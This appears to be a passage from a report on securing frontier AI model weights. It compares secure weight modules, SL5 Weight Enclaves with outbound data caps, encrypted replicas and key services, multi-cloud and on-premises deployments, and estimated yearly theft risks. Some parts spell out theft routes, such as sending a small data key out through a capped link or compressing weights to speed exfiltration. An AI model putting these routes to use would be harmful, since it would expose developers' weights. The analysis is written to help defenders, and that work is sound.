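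The benchmark behind these figures did not measure attestation, startup or traffic between servers, and it did not test whether the protection works. Protected mode also makes it harder for engineers to find out why a model runs slowly, because NVIDIA's usual tools for this are turned off to avoid leaking the contents of memory.

### A secure module for weights

The attacks above succeed partly because confidential computing was added to general-purpose machines. Gekker and colleagues propose a secure weight module, the kind of HSM-like device that RAND had recommended. It would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case, with no command for reading out the weights.

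Such a device would have far fewer components that could fail. A protected server depends on dozens of components, including an operating system, drivers and firmware, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module's chip would have no operating system and would perform only the operations that a model needs. Gekker and colleagues suggest storing the weights in memory that can be written only once, with fixed circuits that stop them from reaching the memory for inputs and outputs. A separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip performed any other operation. Engineers might be able to prove mathematically that a chip this simple keeps its weights secret, which is impractical for an ordinary GPU.

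Nobody has built such a module. It would need the power of a full GPU inside a sealed case. Each B200 GPU uses about a kilowatt, so the case needs cooling openings that an attacker can't use. A terabyte of weights would also need several chips, which would either all have to fit in the case or be split among modules that exchange encrypted data. The target is a slowdown of less than 10%.

The module's case needs new standards. Gekker and colleagues note that the main American standard for HSMs, FIPS 140-3, was not written with attacks by the most capable states in mind. Leading firms estimate that developing tamper resistance against such attackers would take 18 months to four years. The complete module is probably several years from production, so developers will have to make do with protected servers until then.

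A harder problem is that a model's answers reveal something about the model. Decades of research support the claim that an HSM can use a key billions of times without revealing it. No comparable theory exists for language models, and a company could train an imitation on the module's answers. The module could return only the most likely tokens, add a little noise or watch for suspicious questions, but each measure could make it less useful to honest customers. A fixed chip may also be unable to run next year's model if that model needs a new kind of operation.

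Gekker and colleagues don't propose a way to back up the module. The developer would need a backup because a module that erases itself when attacked will sometimes do so by mistake. But the module's main strength is that it never releases the weights, so nobody can copy them out. The developer could solve this by making the encrypted replicas before loading the first module. A replacement module would prove its identity to the key service, receive the data key and decrypt a replica internally. The developer would still need everything that surrounds the live sites in the present design, including the key holders and the recovery drills.

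A developer would also need spare modules. It can rent ordinary GPUs at short notice if some are free, but it may have to wait months for a specialised device. If every site used the same type of module, one faulty firmware update could make every module erase its weights on the same day.

An impostor could also pose as a genuine module to obtain the data key. Tamper resistance would make it harder to extract a module's signing key, but the manufacturer could still certify a fake module, or a thief could do so with the manufacturer's keys. To guard against this, the developer could install its own secret in each module on delivery and release the data key only to modules that prove they hold that secret.

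Alternatively, modules could pass the weights directly to one another, with no replicas kept outside. Thieves would then have no ciphertext to collect, but the developer would lose the model if all the modules erased themselves together. At the 0.1% yearly chance assumed earlier for a shared cause, this would happen about once in 1,000 years, no matter how many modules the developer bought.

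## Where weights are stored and where they run

No secure module for weights exists yet, so developers have to combine ordinary storage, key services and protected servers. The right combination depends largely on who uses the model. A developer that needs a model only for its own research can keep it in a few guarded buildings, but a bank that isn't allowed to send its data outside needs a running copy in its own data centre. The table compares four arrangements. Its numbers are inferred from the arrangements themselves, because developers rarely publish how many copies they keep.

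| Arrangement | Encrypted replicas | Live sites | Who holds the keys | One disaster | One compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few isolated facilities | One per facility, plus any in storage | One to three | The developer | Stops one facility | Exposes the weights, but they can leave only slowly |
| One provider's regions | At least one per region | Two or more | Usually the provider | Stops one region, or all of them if the fault is in shared software | One administrator's account may open every replica |
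| Several clouds with different chips | At least one per cloud | Three or more | Each provider, or the developer | Stops one cloud | The weakest cloud is enough |
| Customers' premises | One per customer | One per customer | The developer or the company that runs the machines | Stops one customer's service | One customer's building is enough |

A developer can also combine these options, for example by keeping its most dangerous model in isolated facilities and selling a weaker one through cloud providers.

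### Weight Enclaves

In the SL5 Task Force's draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe the first arrangement in detail. They put everything that handles the most sensitive models on a network that may link offices and data centres in several cities but has no connection to the outside world. Within it, a Weight Enclave is a smaller, separately guarded network for the machines that need the weights to train the model, run it or study its inner workings. Engineers can't write and try out code inside an enclave, and they must test and sign every program before it goes in. Any experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place outside the enclaves.

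Each enclave must stay within one facility. A developer may have several enclaves at different facilities but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, so that copying out the weights takes impractically long even if nobody notices the thief. Any transfer too large for this limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as disks.

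Thiergart and colleagues updated the March 2026 draft on 4 June. It is still version 0.1, with 43 controls, and the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* retains the rules on single facilities, physical media and outbound caps. All of this remains a proposal. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of it. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit their companies to building an enclave.

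### What an outbound cap does to recovery

A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. A thief who has broken into an enclave could send out the whole model in 80 seconds on a line that carries 100 gigabits per second. The developer could stretch the theft to a year by capping the line at about 0.25 megabits per second, which is 8 trillion bits divided by the 31.5 million seconds in a year.

The cap slows engineers as much as it slows thieves. If a fire destroys one enclave, restoring the model from another over the capped link also takes a year.

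| Route | Finished model (1 TB) | Training checkpoint (14 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| Line at 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Line at 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 3 hours |
| Encrypted disks, 12 hours by courier | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Link capped at 0.25 megabits per second | 1 year | 14 years |

A courier who takes 12 hours to deliver 1 TB moves data at an average of 185 megabits per second, more than 700 times the cap. A thief who has only broken into the network can't use this route, because somebody has to load the disks and carry them out past the guards. But couriers also depend on roads and airports, and the FAA's outage in November 2026 might have stranded one booked on an American flight.

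If the developer has already placed an encrypted replica in the second enclave, it doesn't need to move the weights. It only has to send the 40-byte wrapped data key, which takes just over a millisecond even over the capped link. The developer still has to deliver each new version of the model by disk, but can do so on an ordinary working day.

The cap also restricts what the model can be used for. A token of text takes about 32 bits, so a link at 0.25 megabits per second carries about 8,000 tokens per second, enough for about 160 conversations at 50 tokens per second each. A public service with a million simultaneous conversations would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a terabyte could leave in 83 minutes. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a cap works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. They suggest removing the model's intermediate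 reasoning from its answers and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. Their main use case is a company whose models carry out AI research internally, which needs far less outgoing data than a public chatbot.

Compression weakens any such cap. The January 2026 paper *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* describes shrinking the weights 16- to 100-fold as achievable, which would let a thief take them in 4 to 23 days instead of a year.

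Running extra live enclaves also weakens the protection from a cap on outgoing data. A thief who has broken into two enclaves can take half the weights from each and finish in six months instead of a year. The developer therefore has to set the caps for all its live enclaves together, and if it adds a second enclave for resilience, it has to lower the cap on both.

### A key fits through any cap

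Encrypted replicas solve the recovery problem but make the cap on outgoing data less effective. Suppose all replicas share a data key and a thief has stolen one from a storage site. If he then gets malicious software into a live enclave, it only has to send out the 32-byte key to decrypt his copy, rather than a terabyte of weights. At 0.25 megabits per second, sending the key takes about a millisecond. A cap low enough to prevent this would also stop the model from answering questions.

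The developer can make the cap useful again by encrypting each enclave's replica with a different data key and keeping that replica inside the enclave. A key stolen from the live enclave then opens only the replica stored there, which a thief would still have to send out through the capped link. Somebody may have copied the delivery disks in transit, so the enclave should re-encrypt the weights with a new key when they arrive and erase the old key.

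A second defence is to keep the data key away from the server's main processor. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators with their own key storage that the rest of the server can't read. The weights would arrive encrypted and be decrypted only inside the accelerator, so malicious software on the server would have neither the plaintext weights nor the key to send out. This would also avoid the attacks on processor memory described earlier. Existing chips don't fully provide this separation. On NVIDIA's Blackwell, for example, the isolation of the GPU's memory still depends on a protected processor. It is unclear whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, according to the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions*.

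The enclave rules apply to systems with direct access to the weights. An encrypted replica does not give that access without its key, so a developer could argue that the rules allow replicas in ordinary cloud storage. But a key is easy to smuggle out, which is a good reason not to store replicas of the most sensitive models there.

### Backup in the SL5 and NIST drafts

Thiergart and colleagues count availability among their goals and build on a NIST catalogue of security controls. That catalogue has a family for contingency planning, which covers backups and alternative sites, but the ten families in their draft do not include it.

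The draft leaves out contingency planning because this first version covers only measures that developers must prepare years ahead, and the complete standard will build on existing baselines that already cover it. The *SL5 Control Catalog* explains that the starting point is Impact Level 6 (IL6), which the US defence department applies to cloud providers that handle secret information. But a second guarded facility takes as long to build as the first, so developers must also choose a recovery site years ahead. A developer that prepared only what the draft lists could end up with one secure enclave and nowhere to restore the model after a fire.

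Ordinary backup rules would also need to change. They usually let the operator copy data to a second site over a network, but the enclave rules prevent this for anything as large as a model.

The Task Force leaves open several questions that affect recovery. One is how far separate guarded areas may share power, cooling and fire suppression, any of which could put them in the same failure domain. Another is whether long-distance links can be made safe from the strongest states at all. A third is how to arrange spare encryption devices on the links between facilities. The draft requires traffic to pass through at least two devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose it. But if either device fails, traffic stops. If each of two devices is out of action for 0.1% of the year at separate times, the link is down for about 17.5 hours a year, compared with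 8.8 for a single device. A spare pair in parallel would reduce this downtime.

Staffing could also delay a recovery. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels may enter the guarded areas unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. At least one person with the highest clearance must also take part in approving operations on the weights. The developer therefore needs enough people with that clearance near each facility to respond at night and during holidays.

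In NIST's draft on AI data centres, Guo and Tomlinson recommend spare hardware, monitoring and frequent checkpoints to keep work going. One technique they describe recalculates only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed, so the other machines don't have to return to the last checkpoint. These measures suit the most common problem, hardware failure, which happens every day and sometimes every hour in the largest data centres. But the draft does not call for a backup at another site, so a data centre could follow all its advice on fault tolerance and still lose its models in a fire like the one in Daejeon.

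Guo and Tomlinson say it is very important to classify weights and protect them from theft, but they don't set a security level or a limit on copies. They recommend confidential computing, continuous checks on every user and device, and human approval for critical steps such as putting a model into production. They also mention that some high-security data centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves, the same idea as the SL5 cap, but they give no figure. NIST took comments on this first draft until 25 September 2026.

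The two drafts differ most on training a model in several places at once. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft links data centres with its own fibre-optic cables to train one model across them. They warn that attackers might intercept the traffic, but they don't advise against training this way. The SL5 rules would largely prevent such training, because the sites have to exchange updates that can be as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day on physical media, though they call this speculative.

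### One provider's regions

A developer that sells its model to the public can give it to a cloud provider to run in several regions. Amazon's Bedrock service can answer requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 from customers in India in either of two Indian regions, according to AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock*. Both regions are therefore live sites, and if one fails, the other can take over as long as it has enough chips.

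These requests never leave India, which helps customers who have to keep their data in the country, but it also means that only those two regions can back each other up. If every country required this, a developer would need at least two live sites in each one for the same resilience. With the yearly risks assumed earlier, 2% for each live site and 0.1% for the key, the risk of theft is 4.1% with two sites in one country and 18% with two in each of five countries.

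A developer that uses Bedrock may also hand over much of its control over the copies of its weights stored there. Poolside, which makes AI coding tools, describes older deployments in which its models are stored encrypted in a Bedrock account that Poolside can't access. A dishonest Poolside employee therefore can't take the weights from that account, but Poolside also can't check for itself how many copies exist or whether the provider has deleted them.

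Mantle is Amazon's newer software for running models on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, Mantle services that handle weights must use signed measurements from a security module to prove which software they are running. AWS designed Mantle so that its staff have no technical means of reading customers' data, which is a stronger promise than a rule against looking. A developer that doesn't use an outside key service still has to trust AWS with nearly every part of the protection.

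Regions that share software can still fail together because of one fault, as Google Cloud's did in June 2025.

### Several clouds with different chips

A second cloud provider protects against such a fault. If each provider were completely down for 10 hours a year, independently of the other, both would be down together for an average of 41 seconds a year. As with any second site, this requires spare chips and a separate route to customers. The developer must also ensure that a fault in its own updates or key service can't stop the model at both providers at once.

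In November 2025, Anthropic became the first leading AI company to have partnerships with all three of the largest cloud providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to elsiejang1. It trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and NVIDIA's GPUs. OpenAI has arranged to add AMD and Broadcom chips to its NVIDIA fleet. These agreements secure scarce computing power, but they don't by themselves show that one cloud could take over another's work.

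Under the earlier assumptions, one live site in each of three clouds gives a yearly theft risk of 6.0%, compared with 4.1% for two live sites. The assumption that every site has the same 2% risk is especially doubtful here because the chips differ in what they can protect. The table shows how elsiejang1 describes the chips around the start of 2026.

| Accelerator | Protection for a model running on it |
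|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Confidential computing on the chip, with attestation |
| AMD Instinct | No protected area on the chip, but an encrypted link to a protected processor |
| Google TPU, version 7 | Secure startup, but no memory encryption on the chip |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | Isolation and attestation by the surrounding server, but no comparable memory encryption on the chip |

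A developer could reserve its most sensitive model for NVIDIA's chips, which Amazon and Google also rent out. It would keep the benefit of separate clouds but lose the variety of hardware, so one serious flaw in NVIDIA's firmware could expose the weights in every cloud. It could also use its Trainium chips and TPUs only for other models. As elsiejang1 points out, such a rule becomes harder to keep as a company uses more kinds of hardware.

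Each kind of chip also needs its own version of the software that runs the model. The developer has to review, measure and approve three programs instead of one, and remove old versions from three release policies. A spare TPU can't run the program written for Trainium, so the developer has to keep every version ready for an emergency.

Leading developers have asked for better protection on these chips. In May 2024, OpenAI listed confidential computing on accelerators first among the security measures it wanted for AI infrastructure. That month, Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out precautions for dangerous capabilities. According to elsiejang1, the framework's highest security level included TPUs with confidential computing and weights that were "generally not accessible to humans". But at a workshop 17 months later, a Google representative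 confirmed that TPUs still lacked this feature and suggested that more demand might lead the company to plan for it.

Anthropic has published the most about how such a system would work. Its paper with Pattern Labs assumes that attackers fully control every machine around the protected area. These publications show that developers regard current chips as inadequate, but not that any company already protects all its live weights in this way.

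### A copy for each customer

Cohere's Model Vault gives each customer a separate running model in the cloud. In September 2026, Cohere added a version that uses confidential computing (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). In this version, the processor and the GPU both run in protected mode, and the customer's software checks an attestation before it sends any data. Cohere also allows only a fixed set of programs to run inside the protected area and makes the system's files read-only.

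The purpose is to hide customers' questions and documents from both Cohere and the cloud provider. The weights are also protected because they are in the same protected memory. Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. The auditors could also check whether the software has any function that would export the weights.

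Giving each customer a separate model increases the number of live copies. This adds little risk if many customers' copies run in the same well-guarded data centre, since an attacker who could steal one could probably have stolen another. It adds much more risk if every copy is in a different building.

On 2 December 2026, Amazon announced that customers could run Anthropic's Claude inside their own data centres, which had not been possible before. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) presents the offer as a way for regulated industries to use Claude on their own premises. OpenAI's models are also becoming available this way, according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

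The service is called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides space, power and cooling, while AWS installs and operates the chips, storage and network, according to KIberblick's *Claude on-premises* (2026). Each installation belongs to one customer or to a group that the customer chooses, such as several public authorities in one country. AWS introduced AI Factories in 2025 with its own Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs (AWS, 2025). The Turkish bank Akbank is an early user of Claude on premises, according to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026). Customers can choose Claude Opus, Sonnet or Haiku, but the more capable Fable is available only in some regions.

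AI Factories rely on Nitro v7, the latest version of Amazon's hardware for isolating workloads. Wheatley reports that it is meant to keep both AWS and Anthropic from reading the customer's data. Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, reports that Amazon also names it as one reason Anthropic agreed to the arrangement. This is plausible because an owner of weights would want strong isolation before putting them in somebody else's building. But a promise about access by operators doesn't cover a customer's technician who physically opens a server.

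Guo and Tomlinson call this kind of situation a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Customers want to keep their data private, the developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the operator has to protect its machines from both the model's software and the customer's. In an AI Factory, the customer also controls physical access to the machines.

Suppose 20 customers each have a live site with the same 2% yearly risk of theft, and the key adds 0.1%. The chance that someone steals the weights at least once in a year is then 33%. The developer gains little resilience from these sites. Each installation serves only its owner, so a bank whose data centre burns down can't switch to a ministry's machines. If the bank also isn't allowed to use the public cloud, it has to pay for a second installation or wait. The 20 encrypted replicas protect the model against permanent loss, but three well-separated ones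 would be enough for that.

### Who unlocks a model on the customer's premises

NVIDIA's reference architecture, described earlier, leaves the keys with the developer even though the customer or an operator runs the machines. It is meant to protect both the developer's weights and the customers' data. NVIDIA contrasts it with two more familiar choices. Customers can use the model over the internet, but then the developer receives their data. Or the developer can hand over the weights, which keeps the data private but exposes the weights.

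The architecture is a published design with named software partners, so companies can build it, but publication doesn't show how many have. NVIDIA describes theft by the owner of the infrastructure as the biggest risk for model providers. That owner can reach the servers at any time, and the architecture does not protect against physical attacks. A developer therefore has to add locks, tamper sensors and contract terms, or accept that a determined customer who owns the servers may be able to extract the weights.

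If the developer runs the key service, it can stop a customer's machines from loading the model again, for example after the customer stops paying or someone seizes the building. However, the customer's service then can't restart while the connection to the developer is down, even though the hardware is all in the customer's own data centre. A local key service would solve this, but the keys would then be in the same building as the replica.

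An installation with no outside connection must keep everything needed to unlock the model on site. Google has offered its Gemini models on customers' premises since 2025 through Google Distributed Cloud, one version of which can run entirely cut off from the internet. The developer can't remotely withdraw its permission to use a model at such an installation. It could set the permission to expire, but then the service will stop unless somebody brings a new one before the deadline.

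### What is in use and what is proposed

| System | Status in December 2026 | Main protection offered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on three large clouds | In use | Differs by cloud and chip |
| Mantle on Amazon Bedrock | In use | Customers' data from AWS staff |
| Cohere's encrypted Model Vault | Available since September 2026 | Customers' data from Cohere and the cloud provider |
| Claude in AWS AI Factories | Announced on 2 December 2026, with early users | Customers' data from AWS and Anthropic |
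| NVIDIA's design for customers' premises | Published design | Weights from the customer, and data from the developer |
| OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest | Developer preview | Weights on machines that the developer doesn't control |
| SL5 Weight Enclaves | Draft standard | Weights from the strongest states |

Products already on sale mostly advertise protection for customers' data, while projects aimed mainly at protecting weights are still designs, previews or drafts. One likely reason is that customers pay for privacy and can ask for proof of it. Nobody outside the developer has the same reason to demand proof that its weights are safe, although their theft could harm many people.

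Protecting weights takes largely the same technology as keeping customers' conversations private, but the requirements are different. A customer needs to know that the operator can't read a conversation that lasts a few minutes. A developer has to protect the same terabyte of weights for months, in every building where the model runs, from people who may include the customer.
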